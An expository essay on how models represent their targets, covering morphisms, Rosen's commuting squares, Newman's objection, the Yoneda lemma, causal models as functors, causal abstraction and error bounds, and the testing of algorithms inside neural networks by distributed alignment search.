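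A diagram that uses dots for people and lines for acquaintance is isomorphic to a group of people if each person matches exactly one dot, each dot matches exactly one person, and a line joins two dots exactly when those two people know each other. A homomorphism, in its usual mathematical form, is weaker. Several people may share a dot, and a line must join the dots of people who know each other but may also join the dots of people who don't. Philosophers do not always mean this weak form. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines structural correspondence with an "if and only if", and Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, criticise a leading defence of the idea for switching between a weak notion and a stronger one.

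The difference determines what a reader can learn from the drawing. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer gave an account of surrogative reasoning, his term for reasoning about a representation to reach conclusions about the thing it represents. In Swoyer's terms, a map preserves a relation if, whenever the relation holds in the target, its counterpart holds in the representation. The map counter-preserves the relation if, whenever the counterpart holds in the representation, the relation holds in the target.

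| Lines drawn | Condition met | Does a line show acquaintance? | Does a missing line show strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four correct ones | both | yes | yes |
| Those four and A–C | preserves only | no | yes |
| Three of the four | counter-preserves only | yes | no |

A map can also merge objects and still preserve some information about them exactly. Phillips (2018), in *What underlies dual-process cognition?*, gives the example of rounding numbers up to a whole number, which sends both 2.3 and 2.8 to 3. For any whole number n, x is at most n exactly when the rounded x is at most n, but the order of 2.3 and 2.8 is lost. Phillips concludes that isomorphism is often too strict a criterion to be useful.

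Newton da Costa and Steven French developed partial isomorphism, which allows for incomplete knowledge. Each relation divides pairs into those that stand in it, those that do not, and those still undecided, and the matching must agree on the decided pairs. Someone who has questioned only A can record A–B and A–D as acquainted and A–C as strangers, and leave the other three pairs undecided. A model that gets a decided pair wrong still fails to match.

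All three relations compare static patterns. A commuting square compares how the world changes with how a modeller infers.

### Rosen's modelling relation

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen used this square to define a model. He introduced it in the third chapter of *Anticipatory Systems*, according to his former student A. H. Louie, who describes it as aligning causal entailment in the world with inferential entailment in a formalism. Suppose a ship divides the day into six watches, numbered 0 to 5, and the port and starboard crews alternate. A passenger models this with two states, "port" and "starboard". Rosen's relation has four parts.

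1. Causality. Time passes and the ship goes from watch w to watch c(w) = (w + 1) mod 6.
2. Encoding. The passenger sees which crew is on deck, so e(w) is port for even w and starboard for odd w. Brette, in *What Robert Rosen would say about rates and spikes*, identifies this step with measurement.
3. Inference. Inside the model, the passenger applies the rule i, which swaps the two crews.
4. Decoding. The passenger reads the result as a prediction about the ship.

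A set of teaching slides, *A Mathematical Model*, states the requirement as "1 = 2 + 3 + 4". As an equation this is c = d∘i∘e, where d is the decoding. Taken literally, it asks too much. Watches 0 and 2 both encode as port, but they lead to watches 1 and 3, and no decoding can recover two different watches from the single answer "starboard". A model that leaves out anything needed to fix the next state would fail. The useful requirement compares readings:

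e(c(w)) = i(e(w)).

```
watch now ──(time passes)──> next watch
    │                             │
  encode                        encode
    v                             v
crew now ───(swap crews)────> next crew
```

Starting from watch 2, waiting and then looking gives watch 3 and the starboard crew. Looking first gives the port crew, from which the model infers starboard, so the two routes agree. Commuting squares like this one define a natural transformation between two dynamical systems, with the world's changes along the top and the model's inferences along the bottom.

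Heinrich Hertz had a similar idea in his *Principles of Mechanics*. Suárez reports in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* that Hertz wanted the "intellectually necessary consequences" of a model to represent the naturally necessary consequences of the system. Suárez discusses a reading on which only the end points of the two processes have to correspond. On this reading, the ship can go through all 101 watches while the passenger notes that 101 is odd and swaps once.

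The square also shows when an encoding records too little. Navies traditionally split one evening watch into two short "dog watches", which makes seven watches a day. Because seven is odd, two alternating crews swap hours from one day to the next, so the watch number alone doesn't determine which crew is on duty. The passenger's inference works if the ship's state also includes whether the day is odd or even, which gives fourteen states instead of seven.

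### Does the target have a structure?

The case for trusting a model can now be stated by premises:

- The target has a structure, that is, definite parts or states with definite relations or changes among them.
- A map from the target to the model preserves that structure, and counter-preserves the relations in question.
- Therefore what the modeller derives in the model holds, once decoded, of the target.

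The argument works for the ship because a square that commutes for one step also commutes for several, as with the clock and the lamp. Establishing the premises for a real thing is difficult, as is deciding how much the conclusion explains.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Representation*, Roman Frigg and James Nguyen explain the difficulty with the opening premise. Scientific models are about things such as planets, populations of rabbits and economic agents, but a morphism can hold only between two structures. Calling a set-theoretic structure isomorphic to a piece of the physical world therefore seems to confuse two kinds of thing.

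One answer, from Patrick Suppes, is that theories match data models, the processed records of measurement, which are structures. Science would then seem to represent data rather than phenomena. Bas van Fraassen replies that for someone using a model, representing a phenomenon and representing the data taken from it are in practice the same. Another answer is that the target itself has the structure. Frigg and Nguyen object that one target can have many structures, depending on how someone describes it. Pero and Suárez agree in a footnote that a physical object is a structure only under a description, and they think that any such description is heavily underdetermined. For example, a ship's day can be described as six watches, twenty-four hours, a track on a chart or a curve of fuel consumption.

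In Rosen's diagram the encoding does this job, and *A Mathematical Model* places encoding and decoding outside both the natural and the formal system, so no theorem within the model can certify them. Passengers must agree beforehand on how to recognise the port crew, and no proof can settle that for them, but once they have agreed, the prediction comes true or it doesn't. *When Will a Modeling Relation Commute?* therefore goes too far in concluding that accepting or rejecting a model is "a very subjective enterprise". The premise still holds in the weaker form that the target yields a structure under a stated measurement procedure, and this supports conclusions about what the same procedure will find later.

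### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman showed that such knowledge would be almost empty, because any collection can be given any structure that has the same number of members. For example, we can give four spoons in a drawer the acquaintance pattern of the four people. We pair each spoon with a different person, in any way we like, and define a relation R that holds between two spoons exactly when their partners know each other. The pairing is then an isomorphism by the definition of R. The 24 possible pairings produce three different relations on the spoons, all with the assigned structure.

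The claim "There is a relation with respect to which the world has structure W" is therefore true of any collection of the right size, so it conveys only how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that the same theorem poses a problem for structural realism, the view that science gets the structure of the world right even when it is wrong about what has that structure.

In the ship example, how easily the model fits depends on whether the rule for "next watch" is chosen before or after the crews are assigned. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the two crews to six watches. If the ship's bell fixes the order of the watches, only two assignments make the square commute: port takes the even watches, or port takes the odd ones. If a defender of the model may instead choose the rule after seeing the assignment, a suitable rule exists for 62 of the 64, all except the two in which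 one crew takes every watch. If the rule must also run through all six watches in a single loop, as the real one does, 20 assignments can be made to fit.

A functor can match the world to a model trivially, even when the arrows of the target are given. Let **1** be the category with one object and only its identity arrow. Every category has a functor to **1**, which sends every object to the one object and every arrow to the identity. Both functor equations hold because the identity composed with itself is the identity. So any system described as a category has a structure-preserving map to a model with a single state that never changes.

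Newman considered how Russell might answer his objection. Russell could admit only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. Newman imagines four events named a, α, β and γ, and a list that links a to each of the others. The relation given by the list is fictitious, but "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs and has a real, though trivial, meaning. Russell could instead admit only important relations. Newman answers that nobody can compare the importance of relations knowing only which things they link, because they all link the same things. He concludes that Russell must allow direct knowledge of some relation, such as which events are next to each other in space and time. It is then hard to see why other knowledge beyond structure should be ruled out. Russell conceded the point in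 a letter to Newman.

Newman's objection was a serious problem for Russell, who had wanted to say that we know only structure. A modeller makes no such claim and can accept Newman's condition, which is to fix the target's relations by measurement or action before looking for the map. The sailors, for example, hear the bell, so they cannot renumber the watches to suit a theory. Action gives a stricter test than measurement because the model must still match after someone changes the system.

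Even with the relations fixed, a match can be trivial. Artiga's example is a cell in a cricket's hearing organ that is on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. The cell's firing rate when on might be 50 times its rate when off, and ultrasound might have 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. Both relations are measurable, and the two states correspond to the two situations. Critics of structural representation therefore argue that even a simple detector has one.

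Artiga replies that an organism or user must exploit the relation between the states, not only the states themselves. A traveller from Paris to Berlin uses the distances between dots on a map, whereas the cricket gains nothing from the ratio of the firing rates. He doubts that this rescues the theory, because the added conditions may now provide the explanation. His example also suggests judging how much a match is worth by counting the candidate assignments that would have failed. For the ship, 62 of 64 assignments fail once the bell has fixed the order. When two alternating states are matched with two others that alternate, two of the four possible assignments fail.

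### Direction and error

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argues that even when the relations are fixed and the map is exact, the map is not what makes one thing represent another, although isomorphism and similarity are common means of representing. An engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge represents the bridge, but the bridge does not represent the graph, and the graph does not represent itself. The bridge is also an emblem of Edinburgh, yet the graph does not represent Edinburgh. Isomorphism cannot account for these cases because it is symmetric, reflexive and transitive.

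Weaker maps help with only part of the problem. A functor from target to model need not come with one back, but every category has an identity arrow on each object and a composite for any two arrows that meet end to end. So if representing something simply means having an arrow to or from it, everything represents itself. It also follows that if the graph represents the bridge and the bridge represents Edinburgh, the graph represents Edinburgh.

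Representations can also be wrong. If a model represents only what it maps to correctly, then a passenger who has misremembered the crews has no model of the ship, though we would naturally say the passenger has a bad one. Pero and Suárez examine a model that treats the molecules of a gas as billiard balls. The model involves abstraction, because it leaves out properties that gases have, such as free expansion into a vacuum. It also involves pretence, because billiard balls are hard and shiny and molecules are neither. Its treatment of viscosity involves both. In the model, viscosity depends on the size and shape of the container, but in experiments the viscosity of a given gas depends only on density and temperature.

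Pero and Suárez show that a plain homomorphism allows pretence but not abstraction. In the acquaintance drawing, it allows extra lines but no missing ones. They judge even this weak condition too strong, because most scientific models leave something out. Swoyer's distinction answers part of the objection, since a modeller may claim only that the lines drawn are correct. It does not help with viscosity, where one of the lines drawn is wrong.

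The usual reply adds a user to the account. In Frigg and Nguyen's formulation, a model represents a target if someone uses it to represent the target by hypothesizing that the two are isomorphic. If the hypothesis is false, the model misrepresents the target. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, similarly holds that homomorphism determines what something could represent, while a separate causal or intentional mechanism determines what it does represent. Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, requires the user's interpretation to allow valid inferences about the target, but not necessarily sound ones.

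Frigg and Nguyen point out that the user's intention is now what makes the thing a representation, and the morphism has become a standard of accuracy, or one style of representing among others. This will disappoint someone who wants to know what representation is, but whether a model matches the world is a question about accuracy, and the morphism still serves as a standard for that. In *The structural view of representation*, Ghins likewise claims only that a transfer of structure is necessary, but not sufficient, for a representation to succeed. Suárez's own theory requires that users direct the model at its target and that the model allow informed users to draw specific inferences about that target. He leaves open what internal structure a model needs for those inferences to be correct, and a commuting square is one answer.

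### Grading a functor by what it forgets

Preserving structure needs degrees if it is to be a standard of accuracy, because otherwise the functor to **1** would count as perfectly accurate. Category theory grades a functor F: C → D by three properties.

- F is faithful if it sends different arrows from A to B to different arrows from F(A) to F(B).
- F is full if every arrow from F(A) to F(B) comes from some arrow from A to B.
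- F is essentially surjective if every object of D is isomorphic to F(A) for some A.

A functor that is full, faithful and essentially surjective is an equivalence, which means the two categories are the same up to isomorphism of objects. For the ship, durations counted in watches instead of hours form a one-object category. Its functor to **1** is full and essentially surjective but not faithful, because it sends both "advance by 1" and "advance by 5" to the identity. The one-state model therefore loses only the distinctions between durations, and it loses all of them.

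The philosophers of physics Hans Halvorson and James Weatherall use such grades to compare theories. They represent each theory as a category whose objects are its models, the situations the theory allows, and whose arrows are the ways one model can be the same as another. They then determine whether two theories have the same content by asking what a functor between their categories forgets. Both categories are mathematical, so the worry that the world is not a structure does not arise.

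Electromagnetism can be formulated in terms of the electromagnetic field or in terms of a potential, from which physicists calculate the field by differentiating. Many potentials give the same field. Voltages at three points along a wire behave similarly, since (5, 3, 0) and (8, 6, 3) both drop by 2 and then by 3. Let V be the category of voltage triples and D the category of pairs of drops, each with only identity arrows. The functor from V to D takes each triple to its drops, so it sends both of these triples to (2, 3). It is faithful, and it is essentially surjective because any drops (a, b) come from the triple (a + b, b, 0). It is not full, because the two triples have the same image, which has an identity arrow, but no arrow joins the triples themselves. In the usual terminology, the functor forgets structure, here the absolute level of the voltage.

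We can add to V an arrow from one triple to another whenever adding a constant to all three voltages turns the first into the second. Adding 3 takes (5, 3, 0) to (8, 6, 3), so the missing arrow now exists, and the functor is full. It is still faithful, because at most one constant takes a given triple to another. With these arrows, V and D are equivalent.

Weatherall (2016) finds this pattern in the full theory. The theory of potentials has more structure than the theory of fields if arrows must leave the potential unchanged, but the two are equivalent if arrows may also shift the potential in ways that leave the field alone. Weatherall then compares two versions of Newtonian gravity. In Newton's, a gravitational potential produces a force in flat spacetime, while in a later version spacetime is curved and there is no gravitational force. Clark Glymour had argued that these are different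 theories. Weatherall finds them inequivalent if arrows must preserve the potential and the flat background, and equivalent if arrows may change both together in ways that no motion could reveal. The disagreement is therefore about which differences between models are differences in the world, which the mathematics does not settle.

Halvorson warns against relying on equivalence alone. One of his examples, from logic, can be pictured with an endless row of lamps. Theory one allows any pattern of lamps on and off. Theory two adds that if the first lamp is on, they all are. Both allow as many patterns as there are real numbers, and the only transformation of a pattern is the one that does nothing. The two categories of patterns are therefore equivalent, through any one-to-one pairing of the patterns. But in theory two the sentence "the first lamp is on" settles the state of every lamp. No sentence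 in theory one can do this without contradiction, because a sentence mentions only finitely many lamps. So no translation between the theories preserves which sentences follow from which. The equivalence is as arbitrary as Newman's pairing of spoons with people. Weatherall guards against such cases by requiring the functor to preserve the theories' empirical content, as the step from potentials to fields does.

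### The Yoneda lemma

People sometimes cite the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, as proof that a thing is nothing more than its relations to other things, or that the sum of all models of the world is as good as the world. Let C be a category, A an object of C, and F a functor from C to the category of sets. Let h_A be the functor that sends each object X to the set of arrows from A to X, and each arrow g: X → Y to the function f ↦ g∘f. The lemma states that the natural transformations from h_A to F correspond one to one to the elements of the set F(A), with each transformation α corresponding to the element α_A(id_A).

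The proof is a single commuting square. For any arrow f: A → X, naturality requires

α_X(f) = α_X(f∘id_A) = F(f)(α_A(id_A)),

so the value of α at the identity fixes all its other values. Conversely, any element x of F(A) gives a natural transformation by the rule α_X(f) = F(f)(x). In the category of advances by n watches, h_A is the set of all durations, and F can be the set of six watches. There are infinitely many functions from durations to watches, but only six natural ones, one for each starting watch. The transformation for watch 4 sends the duration n to the watch (4 + n) mod 6.

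Philosophers are interested in the case where F is h_B, which implies that A and B are isomorphic if h_A and h_B are naturally isomorphic. The same holds for arrows into an object. In *On the Structure and Function of Scientific Perspectivism in Quantum Mechanics*, Karakostas and Zafiris (2018) call these incoming arrows perspectives and conclude that the whole network of perspectives can stand in for the object, while any single one is incomplete.

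The positive whole numbers form a category with one arrow from m to n when m divides n. The arrows into 12 come from 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and no other number has this list. But the list includes 12 itself, whose arrow to 12 is the identity arrow that the proof above depends on. An observer who can test divisibility only by 1, 2 and 3 gets the same answers for 6, 12 and 18. Some limited sets of probes are enough to identify an object, though. For example, the maps into a directed graph from a single dot and from a single edge list its vertices and edges, and the way these maps fit together gives the ends of each edge. This determines the graph up to isomorphism. The lemma does not guarantee that the instruments an observer has are enough.

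The Yoneda lemma is also limited to the category it starts with. In the category of sets, the complete network of arrows into a set determines it only up to a one-to-one matching, so it gives only the number of elements. Newman objected that Russell's structural account of knowledge likewise told us only how many things the world contains. Richer knowledge requires a category with richer arrows, which someone has to choose. Applying the lemma to the world and its models requires the world to be an object of the same category as the models, with arrows already given between them. The lemma assumes this premise, which Frigg and Nguyen question.

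## Causal models and the maps between them

A model can agree with everything an observer records and still fail once someone changes the system. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients. Those who take it may recover less often than the others, even if the drug helps everyone. A causal model distinguishes how often treated patients recover from how often patients would recover if doctors treated them all. It consists of a graph of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that produces it from its direct causes. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, for instance by fixing its value, and leaves the others unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of this framework. Functors can describe a single causal model, and natural transformations can describe the match between a detailed model and a coarse one. Mechanisms are usually random, so the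 arrows that represent them have to be random processes.

### Random processes as arrows

In the category of finite sets and stochastic matrices, an arrow f from X to Y gives, for each x in X, a probability f(y | x) for every y in Y. The probabilities for each x add up to 1. Composition sums over the intermediate values:

(g∘f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) · f(y | x).

Suppose severely ill patients receive a drug with probability 0.9 and mildly ill ones with probability 0.1. Patients get a headache with probability 0.3 if they take the drug and 0.1 if they don't. A severely ill patient then has a headache with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28, and a mildly ill one with probability 0.12. Two arrows side by side represent independent processes, so their probabilities multiply.

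Every set also has a copying arrow, which sends x to (x, x) with certainty, and a discarding arrow, which sends every x to the single element of the unit object I. An arrow from I to X is a probability distribution on X. Discarding one of several outputs sums the probabilities over its values. Running a process and then discarding its output is the same as discarding its input, because the probabilities for each input add up to 1. A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category with copying and discarding arrows that obey this law and the expected rules for copies, such as the rule that copying something and discarding one copy changes nothing. Tobias Fritz built a general treatment of probability on this definition in 2020.

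Copying distinguishes functions from processes that involve chance. Tossing a fair coin and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, each with probability ½, whereas tossing two coins gives four outcomes, each with probability ¼. An arrow f is deterministic if applying f and then copying gives the same result as copying first and applying f to each copy separately. Among stochastic matrices, only functions are deterministic in this sense. The doubling maps therefore no longer form a natural transformation, as they did for sets and functions, once random arrows are included.

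### A causal model as a functor

Suppose severity S influences both the dose A and recovery R, and the dose also influences recovery. Half of all patients are severely ill, and the other probabilities are as follows.

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the drug | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Recovers without it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recovers with it | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The string diagram has one box for each mechanism, and the dots copy values:

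```
              ┌──[ dose ]──●──────────────── A
              │            └──┤          │
[ severity ]──●───────────────┤ recovery ├── R
```

The graph generates a Markov category, whose arrows are all the diagrams one can draw from these boxes with copying and discarding. A causal model is a functor from this category to the category of finite sets and stochastic matrices that preserves ⊗, copying and discarding. It assigns a set of values to each wire and a stochastic matrix to each box, and these choices determine the matrix of every larger diagram. Such functors are the same thing as causal Bayesian networks whose variables take finitely many values. Brendan Fong treated such graphs categorically in 2013, and *Causal inference by string diagram surgery* (2019), by Bart Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Fabio Zanasi, describes interventions as cuts in string diagrams.

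To intervene on the dose, we remove its box and leave A as an open input:

```
                       A ──●──────────────── A
                           └──┤          │
[ severity ]──────────────────┤ recovery ├── R
```

Setting the open input to 1 treats everyone. In the uncut model, 74% of untreated patients recover but only 54% of treated patients do, because nine in ten treated patients are severely ill. After the cut, 70% recover if everyone takes the drug and 50% if nobody does. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, even though the rate in the uncut model is 20 points lower among treated patients.

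The cut changes the diagram before the functor assigns any numbers, so it can have different effects on diagrams that produce the same numbers. Consider a model without severity, in which half of all patients take the drug and the drug alone lowers the recovery rate from 74% to 54%. This model gives A and R the same joint distribution as the model with severity, but cutting its diagram leaves both recovery rates unchanged, so it predicts that treating everyone would do harm. Records of doses and recoveries cannot distinguish the two models, but a randomized trial can.

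### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Suppose patients may take two pills, A and B, each coded 0 or 1, and a pharmacist records only the number taken, D = A + B. The detailed model L has variables A, B and an effect Y. The coarse model H has only D and Y. The pharmacist can rely on H if setting D in H predicts what happens when someone sets A and B.

Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, who work at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, turn this requirement into a general definition. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat a query, such as "how is Y distributed when someone sets D?", as an arrow from the type of its input to the type of its output. A model is then a functor that answers each query with a stochastic matrix. An abstraction matches each type X of H with one or more types π(X) of L, and has a surjective function τ_X from the values of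 π(X) to the values of X. It also matches each query Q_H: X → Y with at least one query Q_L: π(X) → π(Y) such that

τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X.

This is the consistency equation. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising must give the same distribution as summarising the intervention first and using the coarse model. For the pills, τ_D adds the doses, and τ_Y leaves Y alone:

```
(A, B) ──(set A and B in L)──> Y
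  │                            │
 add                         keep
  v                            v
  D ────────(set D in H)─────> Y
```

Whether the square commutes depends on how the pills work.

| A | B | D | Y if Y = A + B | Y if Y = 2A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If Y = A + B, the coarse mechanism Y = D makes the square commute. If Y = 2A + B, setting D = 1 gives Y = 1 or Y = 2, depending on which pill is taken. A random mechanism doesn't help, because H would have to give a single distribution for D = 1, while L gives Y = 1 for one pill and Y = 2 for the other, each with certainty. So no exact abstraction exists with this summary. A coarser outcome would allow one, for example an outcome that records only whether Y is 0, 3 or in between.

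Lorenz and Tull describe two ways of matching the queries. A downward abstraction has a functor π from the queries of H to those of L, which sends "set D" to "set A and B". The functions τ form a natural transformation from L's answers, taken along π, to H's answers. The doses remain open inputs, so one square covers all four settings. An upward abstraction starts from particular interventions in the detailed model, as most earlier definitions did. A partial map ω sends both "A = 0, B = 1" and "A = 1, B = 0" to "D = 1". It is undefined on "A = 1" alone, because that intervention does not determine D. A downward abstraction with surjective τ becomes an upward one when values are substituted for the open inputs.

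Upward abstractions can also leave out interventions that nobody performs. Suppose Y = 2A + B, and the pharmacist never hands out B without A. If ω is undefined on "A = 0, B = 1", the coarse model that sends D = 0, 1, 2 to Y = 0, 2, 3 is exact for the remaining interventions, although no downward abstraction exists. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced matches of this kind in 2017 as exact transformations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions without anyone knowing where L represents each variable of H. A constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019, specifies this by dividing the variables of L into separate blocks, one for each variable of H, possibly with some left over.

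In a standard example of a constructive abstraction, 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign runs one of several advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33, and replaces the final count with whether that count exceeds 49. Setting the first group's total to 20 corresponds to any choice of 20 yes-voters in that group, and every choice gives the same result. If one voter's ballot counted twice, two such choices could give different results, as with the unequal pills.

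### Matching the mechanisms too

A query-level abstraction compares only the coarse and detailed models' answers to queries. A component-level abstraction also maps each mechanism of the coarse model to a diagram of detailed mechanisms. Each coarse mechanism must satisfy its own consistency equation, and the abstraction must translate the query diagrams correctly.

The difference appears when the coarse model leaves out an intermediate variable. Suppose the dose W determines how much of a drug reaches the blood, Z, which determines both pulse X and temperature Y, and every mechanism is a function. The coarse model omits Z and has separate mechanisms from W to X and from W to Y. The two models agree on every query about W, X and Y. But each coarse mechanism translates into absorption followed by an effect, so the translated diagram contains two absorption boxes (W to Z), while the detailed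 diagram contains one. Running absorption once and copying the result is equivalent to running it twice on the same input only if absorption is deterministic, as with the coin. A component-level abstraction therefore exists if the diagrams treat every box as a function, which is reasonable for a neural network, but not if the rules for diagrams allow boxes to be random.

Lorenz and Tull prove exactly when a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanisms. The condition depends on a set for each coarse variable, containing all the detailed variables that can influence its block along a path avoiding the blocks of its direct causes. If the boxes are functions, no coarse variable's set may contain a variable from another coarse variable's block. If the boxes may be random, the sets for different coarse variables must not overlap. In the drug example, the sets for pulse and temperature both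 contain Z.

The stronger condition makes checking easier. Once the diagrams are set up correctly, one commuting square for each mechanism guarantees agreement under every combination of interventions on the coarse variables, so there is no need to test the interventions separately or mention them in the definition. Whether every useful constructive abstraction has this form is an open question.

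Otsuka and Saigo (2022) had already connected causal models by natural transformations, but in a more restricted form, which Lorenz and Tull consider better suited to relating equivalent models than to relating a detailed model to a coarser one. Markus Englberger and Devendra Singh Dhami independently proposed, in *Causal abstractions, categorically unified* (2025), that abstractions are natural transformations between causal models seen as functors. According to Lorenz and Tull, this definition, after a correction, covers exactly the constructive abstractions that extend to the mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull start from queries instead, so their definition also covers exact transformations, abstractions that only preserve answers, and abstractions that preserve counterfactuals (what would have happened to the same patient under another dose). It also applies to quantum circuits, where general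 copying is impossible.

### Approximate abstraction

Few summaries of real systems are exact. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, measure how far a square is from commuting. Their transformations include a map from detailed measurements to coarse ones and an intervention kernel in the opposite direction. For each coarse intervention, the kernel gives the probabilities of the detailed interventions that might carry it out. For "set D = 1", it might assign probability 1/2 to each of the two pills.

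The error compares the coarse model's predicted distribution with the one obtained by drawing a detailed intervention from the kernel, running it in the detailed model and summarising the outcome. If a fair coin decides which of these two distributions a value is drawn from, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits the value reveals about the coin toss on average. The distance between the distributions is the square root of this divergence. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. The error of a transformation is the largest distance over all coarse interventions, including no intervention.

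Suppose Y = 2A + B, and the coarse model predicts that D = 1 leads to Y = 1 or Y = 2 with equal probability. If pharmacists choose the pill at random, this prediction is correct and the error for this intervention is 0. If they always hand out A, Y is always 2. Observing Y then gives 0.31 bits of information about the coin, and the distance is 0.56. Always handing out B gives the same distance. If the pharmacists' habit is unknown, no other prediction has a smaller worst-case error. The prediction is exact only when the pharmacists choose at random, and even then pill A has twice the effect of pill B.

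Rischel and Weichwald prove that errors accumulate at most by addition. If f goes from model M to M′ and g goes from M′ to M″, then

error(g∘f) ≤ error(f) + error(g).

The proof puts the two squares together. Replacing one process in a chain with another at distance d changes the whole chain by at most d, so by the triangle inequality the total change is at most the sum of the two changes.

With other common measures, the error of two simplifications together can exceed the sum of their separate errors. Rischel and Weichwald's counterexample has two air conditioners with 100 settings each and a temperature from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other. They compare the models' predictions when both air conditioners are at setting 100. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one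 distribution predicts another, is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model in about 1% (the paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give about 1%). With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors are 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the two together, which is below their sum of 0.42.

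The bound concerns successive abstractions of a whole model, not successive links in a causal chain. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) shows that an abstraction can have no error for the effect of X on Y or of Y on Z, but still be wrong about the effect of X on Z. For example, let X be a fair coin, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 exactly when X and Y agree. In a simplified model, Y still copies X, but Z is another fair coin toss. Setting X gives the same Y in both models, and setting Y makes Z a fair coin in both, since X is still random. But setting X makes Z always 1 in the original model and a fair coin in the simplified one. The effects of X on Y and of Y on Z come from different interventions, so chaining them misses X's direct influence on Z.

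The additive bound can also cover the error between a model and the world. Rischel and Weichwald imagine a game in which one player picks an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to perform it in the world and measure the result, or to draw a result from the model. The other player sees the intervention and the result, and states a probability that the result is real. Under a suitable scoring rule, the best possible average score for a given intervention equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between world and model. Suppose experiments show that a detailed drug model is within distance 0.1 of reality, and a summary of that model has an error of 0.2. The summary is then within 0.3 of reality, with no need to repeat the experiments. This works only if the coarse interventions and measurements mean in practice what the transformation assumes.

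### Looking for algorithms inside neural networks

For a neural network, the detailed model is known completely. Each neuron is a variable, and the weights give the mechanism that computes it from earlier neurons. To learn how a network solves a task, researchers can propose an algorithm as the coarse model and test whether it abstracts the network.

The variables of the algorithm rarely correspond to individual neurons. Suppose a small network computes 2A + B with two hidden neurons, u = A + B and v = A − B, and the output 1.5u + 0.5v. Neither neuron encodes A on its own. A base input (A, B) = (0, 1) gives u = 1, v = −1 and the output 1, and a source input (1, 0) gives u = v = 1 and the output 2. In an algorithm with separate variables for A and B, copying A from the source to the base gives (1, 1) and the output 3. In the network, copying u leaves the output at 1, and copying v changes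 it to 2. But the coordinates a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2 equal A and B, so copying a and keeping b fixed gives u = 2, v = 0 and the output 3, as in the algorithm.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned this into a method called distributed alignment search, which learns the coordinates:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm with an inner variable, a layer of the network and some number of coordinates to represent the variable.
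2. An alignment map φ, an invertible function, changes the coordinates of the hidden states for a base input and a source input. The chosen coordinates of the source replace those of the base, φ⁻¹ changes back, and the network finishes its run.
3. The algorithm runs on the base input with its inner variable set to the value it has for the source.
4. Gradient descent adjusts φ, but not the network, to make the two outputs agree.

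The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Swapping in values that arise from other inputs is a limited kind of intervention, but it avoids many hidden states that the network never reaches by itself. In Lorenz and Tull's terms, φ first turns the network into an equivalent model, and the algorithm is an abstraction of that model.

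Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task with four blocks of numbers, in which the answer is "yes" if "block 1 equals block 2" and "block 3 equals block 4" are both true or both false. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with a three-layer network that had 16 neurons per layer and solved the task with over 99% accuracy. One candidate algorithm checks both equalities and then compares the answers. With flexible non-linear maps, this algorithm matched the network almost perfectly in every layer. With orthogonal maps, essentially the rotations and reflections that Geiger and colleagues used, the match was much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones. On its own, that result would suggest that the network represents the two equalities early and has combined them by the third layer.

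### Can any algorithm match any network?

Sutter and colleagues prove that without restrictions on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four mild conditions: (1) there are countably many possible inputs, (2) different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, (3) every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output, and (4) the network's layers can fit the algorithm's steps in order. They also prove that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely meets the second condition when its weights are still random, assuming exact arithmetic.

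Suppose an algorithm computes 2A + B by first determining whether the doses A and B are equal, then computing the output from that answer and A. Suppose also that a network never compares the doses, but has a different hidden state for each of the four inputs. The map can relabel each state as a pair: whether the doses are equal, and the full input. Eight such pairs are possible, and inputs produce four of them. The other four arise only when an experimenter swaps in the answer from another input. The map can send each of these to an otherwise unused hidden state from which the network happens to give the output that the algorithm requires. Every test then succeeds. This is related to Newman's objection, since the experimenter may construct the correspondence to suit the claim.

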